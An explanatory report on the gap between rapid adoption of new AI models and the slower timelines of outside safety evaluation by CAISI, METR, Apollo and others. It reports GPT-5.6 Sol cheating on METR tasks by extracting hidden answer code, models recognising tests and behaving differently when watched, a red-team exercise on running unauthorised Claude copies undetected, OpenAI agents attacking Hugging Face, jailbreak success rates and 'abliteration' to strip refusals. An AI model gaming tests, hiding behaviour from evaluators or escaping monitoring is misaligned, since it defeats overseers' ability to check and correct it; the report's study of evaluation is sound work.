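# How fast new AI models spread and how long outside safety evaluation takes

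## What counts as a release and what counts as external evaluation

The Chinese company DeepSeek's AI app became the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store on 27 January 2025, and the US government published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. People often take up AI products within days, while tests by anyone outside the company that built them come out weeks or months later, if at all. Outside testers check things that ordinary users can't, such as whether a system could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past its refusals. The delay is hard to measure because a system can become public by several routes on different days, and people use the word "evaluation" for anything from weeks of hands-on attack to a review of company paperwork.

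### Models and products

A model is the trained AI system itself, a huge set of numbers (its "weights" or "parameters") that determine what output follows from an input. A product is the app, website, software feature or programming interface through which people use a model. Thousands of products may share a model, and a product may use more than one. Companies also add parts that aren't in the model, such as web search or filters that block some requests and answers.

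DeepSeek's app ran on DeepSeek-V3, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Government testers examined R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, as listed in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* from NIST, the US standards agency. The list omits the January version of V3 but includes R1, which DeepSeek had added to the app that same month as an optional mode, so the results were relevant to what people were using. However, the testers evaluated the models, so their findings are not an assessment of the app itself.

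The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that did this work, later assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. For that test, in July 2026, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Even when the version matches, a company can add filters to its service that are not in the weights, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests run through a developer's own service might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

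A product can also change while the model inside it stays the same, as when a chatbot that could only answer questions becomes able to operate other software. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives new tools, longer inputs and access to further training as examples of changes that might justify a fresh test after release.

### Four ways a model reaches people

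A new app is the easiest kind of launch to track, since app stores rank downloads and research firms count them. Each user has to find and install the app, which slows its spread, even when it spreads as fast as DeepSeek's did. The company can end the release by shutting down the servers the app depends on. An app store can also delist the app, but that alone doesn't stop installed copies from working.

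Putting a new model behind an existing product is the fastest possible way to spread it, and also among the easiest to undo. The company can move all of the product's users to the new model overnight, some without their noticing, and download charts won't show the change. It can also switch back overnight if it has kept the old model running.

The third route is a programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Outsiders have trouble seeing how widely a model is used this way, because the end users are those companies' customers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A developer can cut off its own API, but this breaks whatever its customers have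 built on it. DeepSeek could not have stopped all use of V3.1 this way, because it had also published the weights.

An open-weight release cannot be undone. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the developer's app or API. The developer can delete the original files but not the copies, and users don't have to install later fixes. CAISI noted of GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which alters the model to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

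Withdrawing a model by any of these routes stops further use, but it doesn't remove malware that people have already written with it.

Many models are released by more than one route, on different days. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights separately, according to NIST's list of its centre's publications. A delay is best measured from the first day the general public could use the model by any route. The day the weights come out is also worth recording, because the model cannot be recalled after that, whatever tests find.

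### What makes an evaluation external

External evaluation is the testing of a model or its safeguards by people who do not work for its developer. Several activities with similar names do not count, because they involve either no testing or no outsiders.

A developer's own tests are not external evaluation. They are often the earliest tests and the ones with the fullest access, so they are worth taking seriously, but the company chooses what to measure and publish. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had built itself, whose tasks were not in the model's training data. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

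Paid red-teaming is harder to place. Red-teamers attack a model on purpose, trying to make it do what it shouldn't, and companies hire outside specialists for this. The skill comes from outside, but the company usually sets the targets and decides what happens to the findings. People hired on those terms are working for the developer, and their work belongs with its internal tests. A contract that left the methods and the right to publish with the tester would be another matter.

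Auditors of procedures check whether a company has the controls it promised and follows them, and may never examine the model itself. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audit. The companies' other pledges concern internal teams, control standards and board reviews, which suggests that the auditors will check controls more than test models, though they could do both.

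Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, or by users' votes between pairs of answers. Outsiders run many of them and can add a new model within days. Most measure how well a model does something useful and don't test its safeguards. Counting a leaderboard entry as an external safety evaluation would make the delay between release and evaluation look very short.

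The developers have their own account of what outside testing is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, sorts third-party assessments by three functions:

- **Confirmation** is a check on the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun its tests, review their design, or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough.
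- **Robustness** means that assessors bring methods of their own, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra hands. This is where much paid red-teaming fits, so the Forum's "third-party assessment" is wider than external evaluation as defined above.

The Forum acknowledges that rerunning a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which assessors often can't get. It also notes that a document review covers safeguards as designed, but they may work differently in practice. The lack of technical standards also makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

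It is still an account written by the companies under assessment, and it lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Confirmation is nearly impossible without the developer's records. However, an uninvited tester can apply independent methods to a public model, as CAISI did with the DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute puts more weight on outsiders' need for someone without a conflict of interest to check companies' claims, and for governments to get advance warning. When it wrote this, before February 2025, it considered the science too young for a test result to certify that a system is safe. An external evaluation can find a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety.

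### Who the evaluators are

The US government's evaluator has had three names since the spring of 2025. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI, still inside NIST (NIST, 2025). The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 uses that name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that at the end of September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the evaluator the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, very probably because of that order.

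CAISSI is a taxpayer-funded part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure US dominance of international standards. This gives it a stake in how Chinese models score, and Lutnick greeted the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". Its measurements may still be sound. The center judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, which would be surprising if it were simply trying to make Chinese models look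 bad.

CAISSI's ties to the White House have grown closer. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

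The government has not claimed the power to compel access. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and it explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that CAISI had no role in the order, though Reuters later described it as having a role in the resulting framework. Outsiders could not check the framework itself, because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

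Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is also a publicly funded government body. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It too depends on consent. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British but had now dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If these reports are right, a foreign government could end the institute's early access to American models by asking developers to withhold them, and restore it by withdrawing the request.

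The best-known private evaluators are small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests for deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models have the knowledge to help someone make a dangerous virus. METR and SecureBio rely largely on philanthropic donations, as Apollo did at first. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. University groups are funded by research grants and mostly test models they can download or buy access to.

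None of these private groups can force a developer to grant access, so an evaluator whose best work requires early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This dependence has little to do with who pays salaries. NPR's Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the field's independence. The problem does not arise with open-weight models, which cannot be recalled but which anyone with enough computing power can test without permission.

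### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Evaluations measure three properties. Capability is what a model can do when a tester works hard to bring it out. Safeguard strength is how well its training, filters and monitoring keep it from giving harmful help. Behaviour, which researchers often call propensity, is what the model tends to do when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it misleads its users or cheats on a task. A result on one property doesn't establish the others. For example, a very capable model may refuse nearly every dangerous request that a weaker model would help with. A model that reliably refuses such requests may still give slanted answers to people with no bad intentions.

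Testers measure capability in several ways. The AI Security Institute described automated question sets, which are quick and broad but don't resemble real use. It also described tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Experts can also probe a model by hand. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area didn't prove that a model was harmless in another.

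The GLM-5.2 assessment required different set-ups for testing capability and safeguards. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, since a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. It used the public versions for the safeguard tests. One capability test, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can from each. GLM-5.2 looks the least worrying of the three models on this test, with 21.4% of the available markers of success, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

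CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks but have no openly malicious purpose. Based on the first result alone, the safeguards would have seemed fairly good.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, too, one property did not predict the others. DeepSeek's models were less capable, with the best American model solving over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. But NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to defeat refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, a behaviour that neither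 a hacking benchmark nor a jailbreak test would have detected.

A model's behaviour can also distort the other measurements. The AI Security Institute raised the possibility that a system could fail particular tests despite having the ability they measure, so a low score would not show that the ability is absent. Safeguard results also go out of date sooner than capability results, at least for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can change a filter the day after the test. CAISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact and tried to get past them only with prompts, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model after downloading it.

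## How long external evaluation takes and how much time it gets

Outside evaluators say that a thorough test of a substantially new model often takes at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. Published figures for how long testers had before a release are usually between three working days and three weeks. Testers with only a week can still run their automated tests, but they tend to drop slower work, such as designing new experiments when the old ones are no longer very informative.

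### The stages of an evaluation

External evaluation has no standard timetable. A few dated cases give rough durations for some stages, and the work required sets a minimum for others. Stages can overlap, and few evaluations include all of them.

An evaluation starts with an agreement on confidentiality and on what the evaluator will get. For METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" one through an API, the raw chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. The testers then have to connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it through a task. OpenAI notes that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, so a harness that suits the model badly can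 lower its score for reasons that have little to do with the model. Testers whose harness already fits can probably start within a day or so, but rebuilding a harness could use up much of a one-week window. Software can do most of the technical set-up, but people still have to negotiate the terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that common standards and a dedicated contact person at the company would save time.

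Automated tests need the least human attention. Once the questions or agent tasks are written, a computer can run and score them in hours or days, depending on how long each task takes, how often the testers repeat it and how many requests the developer lets them send. Deeper access can shorten the testing. If testers can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate its performance directly instead of asking the same question many times. Writing good tests takes much longer than running them, so testers need most of them ready before the model arrives.

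A low score on the first run may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by changing its prompts and tools, giving it more time or training it further. Software can try hundreds of variations, but someone usually has to read the failures and work out whether the model or the set-up caused them. A short evaluation period limits this stage most. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new methods, build a harness suited to the model or rerun failed tests, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

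Expert red-teaming can take days or weeks. CAISI had one week with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's Substack compilation of quotes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests at release. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly an outsider. Programs can replay and vary known attacks, but experts look for new ones, and it is hard to predict how many days that will take.

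Uplift studies, which need human participants, are the slowest stage. Researchers can automate the scoring, but they still have to recruit people and wait for them to do the task. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work lasts as long as the laboratory work does. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the study. A study that begins when the evaluator first gets access will usually end after the release, unless the researchers run it on an earlier model and argue that the results carry over to the new one.

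Analysis can show that a seemingly finished result is unreliable. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval for the last estimate of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Programs can flag suspicious runs, but people have to decide what counts as cheating and what to do about it.

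Developers often read evaluation reports before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR informally understood that the team would only look for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". METR did not say how long the review took. The EU's Code of Practice limits the wait in a related case, when outsiders test a model in good faith after it reaches the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers' disclosure rules must let these testers publish within 30 business days unless the risk justifies a longer wait, so the wait could be longer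 than the testing.

A developer can act on findings long before the public sees them. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR had preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first version. Both timelines come from miclchen's compilation. Findings delivered on this schedule can influence the release decision only if the developer can still change its plans in the last few days.

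### The 20-business-day standard

Two documents specify how much time evaluators need. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, evaluation teams should get enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 entitles independent external evaluators to the same.

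The other document is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that founded and chairs the Forum. In the sentence miclchen quotes, AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

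The Code offers 20 days as an example, and AEF-1 leaves room for quicker work on minor updates. Neither text makes 20 days a strict minimum, although Charnock and colleagues describe the Code as requiring it for most evaluations. The Code also exempts a developer from external evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

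Evaluators wrote AEF-1 and have an interest in asking for more time, but their reasons are plausible. With four weeks, testers can build tests suited to the model and repeat them often enough to separate a real ability from luck. Based on how evaluators work, Charnock and colleagues expect this to reveal more hidden capabilities and reduce false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one team a model for one week and another team the same model for four, then comparing their findings.

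Longer windows have drawbacks for the developer, which has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators and may have to postpone the release. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before they release it. To give testers 20 business days without a delay, a company has to hand over an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through development), and the testers may spend a month on a model rather different from the one the public gets. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model for four weeks before release, but it would lose that time on the market.

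### The time evaluators got

The table shows pre-release periods that developers or evaluators have disclosed in system cards and METR's reports. Most are quoted from miclchen's compilation, which Claude Opus 4.6 researched and miclchen spot-checked. The compilation has at least one error, since it credits the paper by Charnock and colleagues to "Stein et al." Some entries have independent support. METR's report confirms that access to GPT-5 began four weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's system cards that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

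| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time | Approximate weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days from access to the end of testing | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days' access to an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks' work | 15 |
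| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks' work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days' testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 |
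| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days on two checkpoints | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |

GPT-5 came closest to the standard, with exactly 20 business days between METR's first access and the release, although it isn't clear that METR kept access until the end. Most of the other periods are about a quarter of the standard, and UK AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 are 15% of it. The table doesn't show that the periods are getting shorter, because METR had under a week with o1-preview in 2024 and the later short periods mostly involve other evaluators and another developer.

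An access window runs from when testers get a model until they lose access or the model is released, whichever comes first. Working time is usually shorter, because part of the window goes on set-up and part may fall on a weekend. If the developer supplies a new checkpoint halfway through, as SecureBio's two versions of GPT-5.5 suggest can happen, testers may have to repeat work. They also have to stop early enough for the developer to read the results, but they can keep analysing saved transcripts after their access ends. The discrepancy for o3 and o4-mini may only reflect a difference in counting, since 15 working days are three weeks.

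Team size matters too. Ten people working for a week have more total hours than two people working for a month, but the larger team can't run a three-week experiment in that time. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare long and short windows, and reports that give the length of an evaluation rarely give the number of testers.

The table is also a biased sample, because it contains only periods that somebody chose to disclose. Developers have little reason to publicize a very short period, but METR tends to mention the time as a limitation ("only three weeks" for o3, for instance), which would make short periods more likely to appear. It is unclear which effect is larger. A more serious problem is that the table omits models that had no external testing before release, whose entries would be zero. Every row is also for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have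 worked with outside evaluators for years. An average of these rows would probably overstate how much time evaluators get across the industry, and it wouldn't apply to developers that don't cooperate with them.

Older disclosures suggest that some outside testers had more time. Red-teamers worked on versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, and Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither figure measures how long any one person had access, so they are poor comparisons for METR's week with GPT-4.5.

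### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second the following Monday. It launched the model on 5 February, eight weekdays after the second checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing period was shorter than these dates suggest.

Apollo concluded that it would need new experiments and that developing them would take "a significant amount of time". It therefore declined to give a formal assessment at that stage, according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes. Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

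Apollo looks for deception and scheming, which makes a hurried test especially risky. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well until the test is over, so running the existing tests and finding nothing would have been weak evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic could still have cited that result as reassurance in the system card. By declining, Apollo avoided endorsing a result it didn't trust, but the public learned nothing from Apollo about the model's tendency to scheme. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists Apollo, METR and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

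### Attempts to start earlier

If developers won't postpone releases, evaluators can only get more time by starting sooner. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it first beats the previous best on general benchmarks during training. Outside evaluators would then have results from several stages instead of from one rushed week at the end.

METR has tried separating its work from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. As part of this, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for ways to run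 unauthorised copies of the model without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. It is easier to spend three weeks on a test when no product launch is waiting for it. But the developers had to approve any private information that METR published, and a periodic assessment may miss a model that a company trains and releases between rounds.

The US government has also sought earlier access to models. Under the order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give it access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, which are selected organisations that get a model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that gave the full period would roughly meet the evaluators' standard. However, developers can offer less time or none. The government might get some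 extra time between the partners' release and the public one, but private evaluators get nothing from this arrangement. Any minimum would be in the framework, which was still unpublished on 10 September.

The six developers' promise to hire external auditors grew out of an accord they made with the White House on 29 September, which had four commitments but no deadlines. Stan reports that the deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Each company is to hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls a month later. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on the last day, and the accord does not require the auditor to test a model before its release.

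### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint come too late, however long they last. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often well before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these.

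Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently in use. It wanted evaluators to have deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them inspect what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. METR had similar worries after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's bad behaviour fairly overt and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model behaved much better, METR would have trouble telling whether the problem was gone or the model had learned to hide it, and it thinks ordinary pre-release testing could not settle the question.

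Apollo proposes embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo's main example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The behaviour behind the attack arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing the finished model couldn't have caught it in time.

I think this argument is strong for risks that arise inside the company. It is weaker for misuse by the public, which depends on the released version and its safeguards.

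Someone still has to test those. Apollo would also benefit from the idea, because it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

A company's own staff know its training runs far better than outside evaluators can. Apollo Research accepts this, but argues that spotting scheming takes separate skills that are not central to building products. Specialists could develop those skills once and use them at several companies, if more than one company gives them access.

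*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant business with the developer and no payment that depended on the findings. They also asked companies to admit several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differed.

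On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
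- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is closer to internal testing than to external evaluation.

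The first three have much more time than the week or so that evaluators usually got before a release, and they can study unreleased models. But their access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

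Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, details the criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could matter a lot, because a worried employee might tell an evaluator where to look. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says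 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Evaluators might not be independent even with generous access. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment at a developer and pending job offers, and that it can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with the job offers. They can't do much about evaluators' hope of being invited back, which is probably stronger in a pilot, where both sides are discussing a larger second phase.

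Access also doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR had the raw chain of thought and a special version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and still couldn't produce a reliable time horizon. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings in their decisions. Apollo's remedy is to have the developer state specific safety claims, such as that training did not reward subversion, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. These claims at least make clear what the access is supposed to establish.

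Testing a model earlier doesn't necessarily mean publishing the results earlier. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press for changes before a release. The public would have to wait for results until the model was released, and possibly longer.

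## How fast new AI products spread and how to measure the gap

During a three-week evaluation, a model with a billion users gets far more untested use than one with a thousand. Estimating that use requires counting users as well as days, but the user figures that companies and journalists publish measure several different things.

### Downloads, accounts and users

App downloads count installations, so someone who tries an app once adds as much to the total as someone who uses it every day. An app's rank on an app store's chart is even less informative, because it only compares the app with its rivals at that moment. When news reports called DeepSeek's app "top-rated", they meant that it was first on the download chart, not that it had the best reviews.

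The number of accounts measures registrations, so it includes people who left long ago and excludes people who use a product without signing in. Total downloads and accounts almost never fall, so they can't show that users are leaving.

Weekly users are people who used a product at least once in seven days, and monthly users are those who used it at least once in a month. In practice, companies count accounts or devices, so one person can be counted twice. The monthly figure is always at least as large as the weekly one and can be several times larger if most people use the product only occasionally. If the gap between release and evaluation is a week or two, the monthly figure includes many people who may not have used the model in that time.

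Downloads of weights are harder to interpret. One download may serve a whole hospital, a hosting company with a million customers, or nobody. Automated systems often download the same files again whenever they start a new server, which inflates the count, while copies shared privately aren't counted. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000%, or roughly elevenfold, since January, but the number of users can't be calculated from that figure.

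ChatGPT's early history shows how easy it is to confuse these units. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and Sam Altman announced a million users five days later. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. In November 2023 OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users. ChatGPT had probably grown a great deal in those ten months, though a reader who ignored the units would think it had not grown at all. By 29 September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, most of them presumably on ChatGPT.

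ChatGPT had to build its first hundred million users from nothing, but a new model that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT today has an existing audience. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for both free and paying users. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each use it on at least one day of the week, so a new default can reach at least 170 million people on an average day, and probably many more. Companies often give a new model to paying customers first or release it over several days, which makes the first day's audience smaller, though it can still be larger than most apps ever reach.

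### DeepSeek's spread in 2025

DeepSeek had no such audience outside China, but its app was still first in Apple's US App Store 17 days after its release. The app-data firm Sensor Tower dated that release to 10 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January, and the app was at the top of the US store seven days later, on 27 January, according to Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* It also led the free charts in several other countries, according to MacRumors' *Budget AI Model DeepSeek Overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*.

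Sources disagree about when even this famous launch began. MacRumors wrote that the app had come out the week before, which is true of R1 but not of the app if Sensor Tower is right. A review of DeepSeek's use in Chinese hospitals puts the first release on 15 January. A ten-day disagreement matters little for an evaluation that took eight months, but it would make the measured gap meaningless for one that took a week.

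The hospital review covers a route of adoption that app charts miss. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements of DeepSeek use. The earliest was from 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. Within a month, 37 of the hospitals had deployed DeepSeek. By the end of June, the researchers had found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 hospitals.

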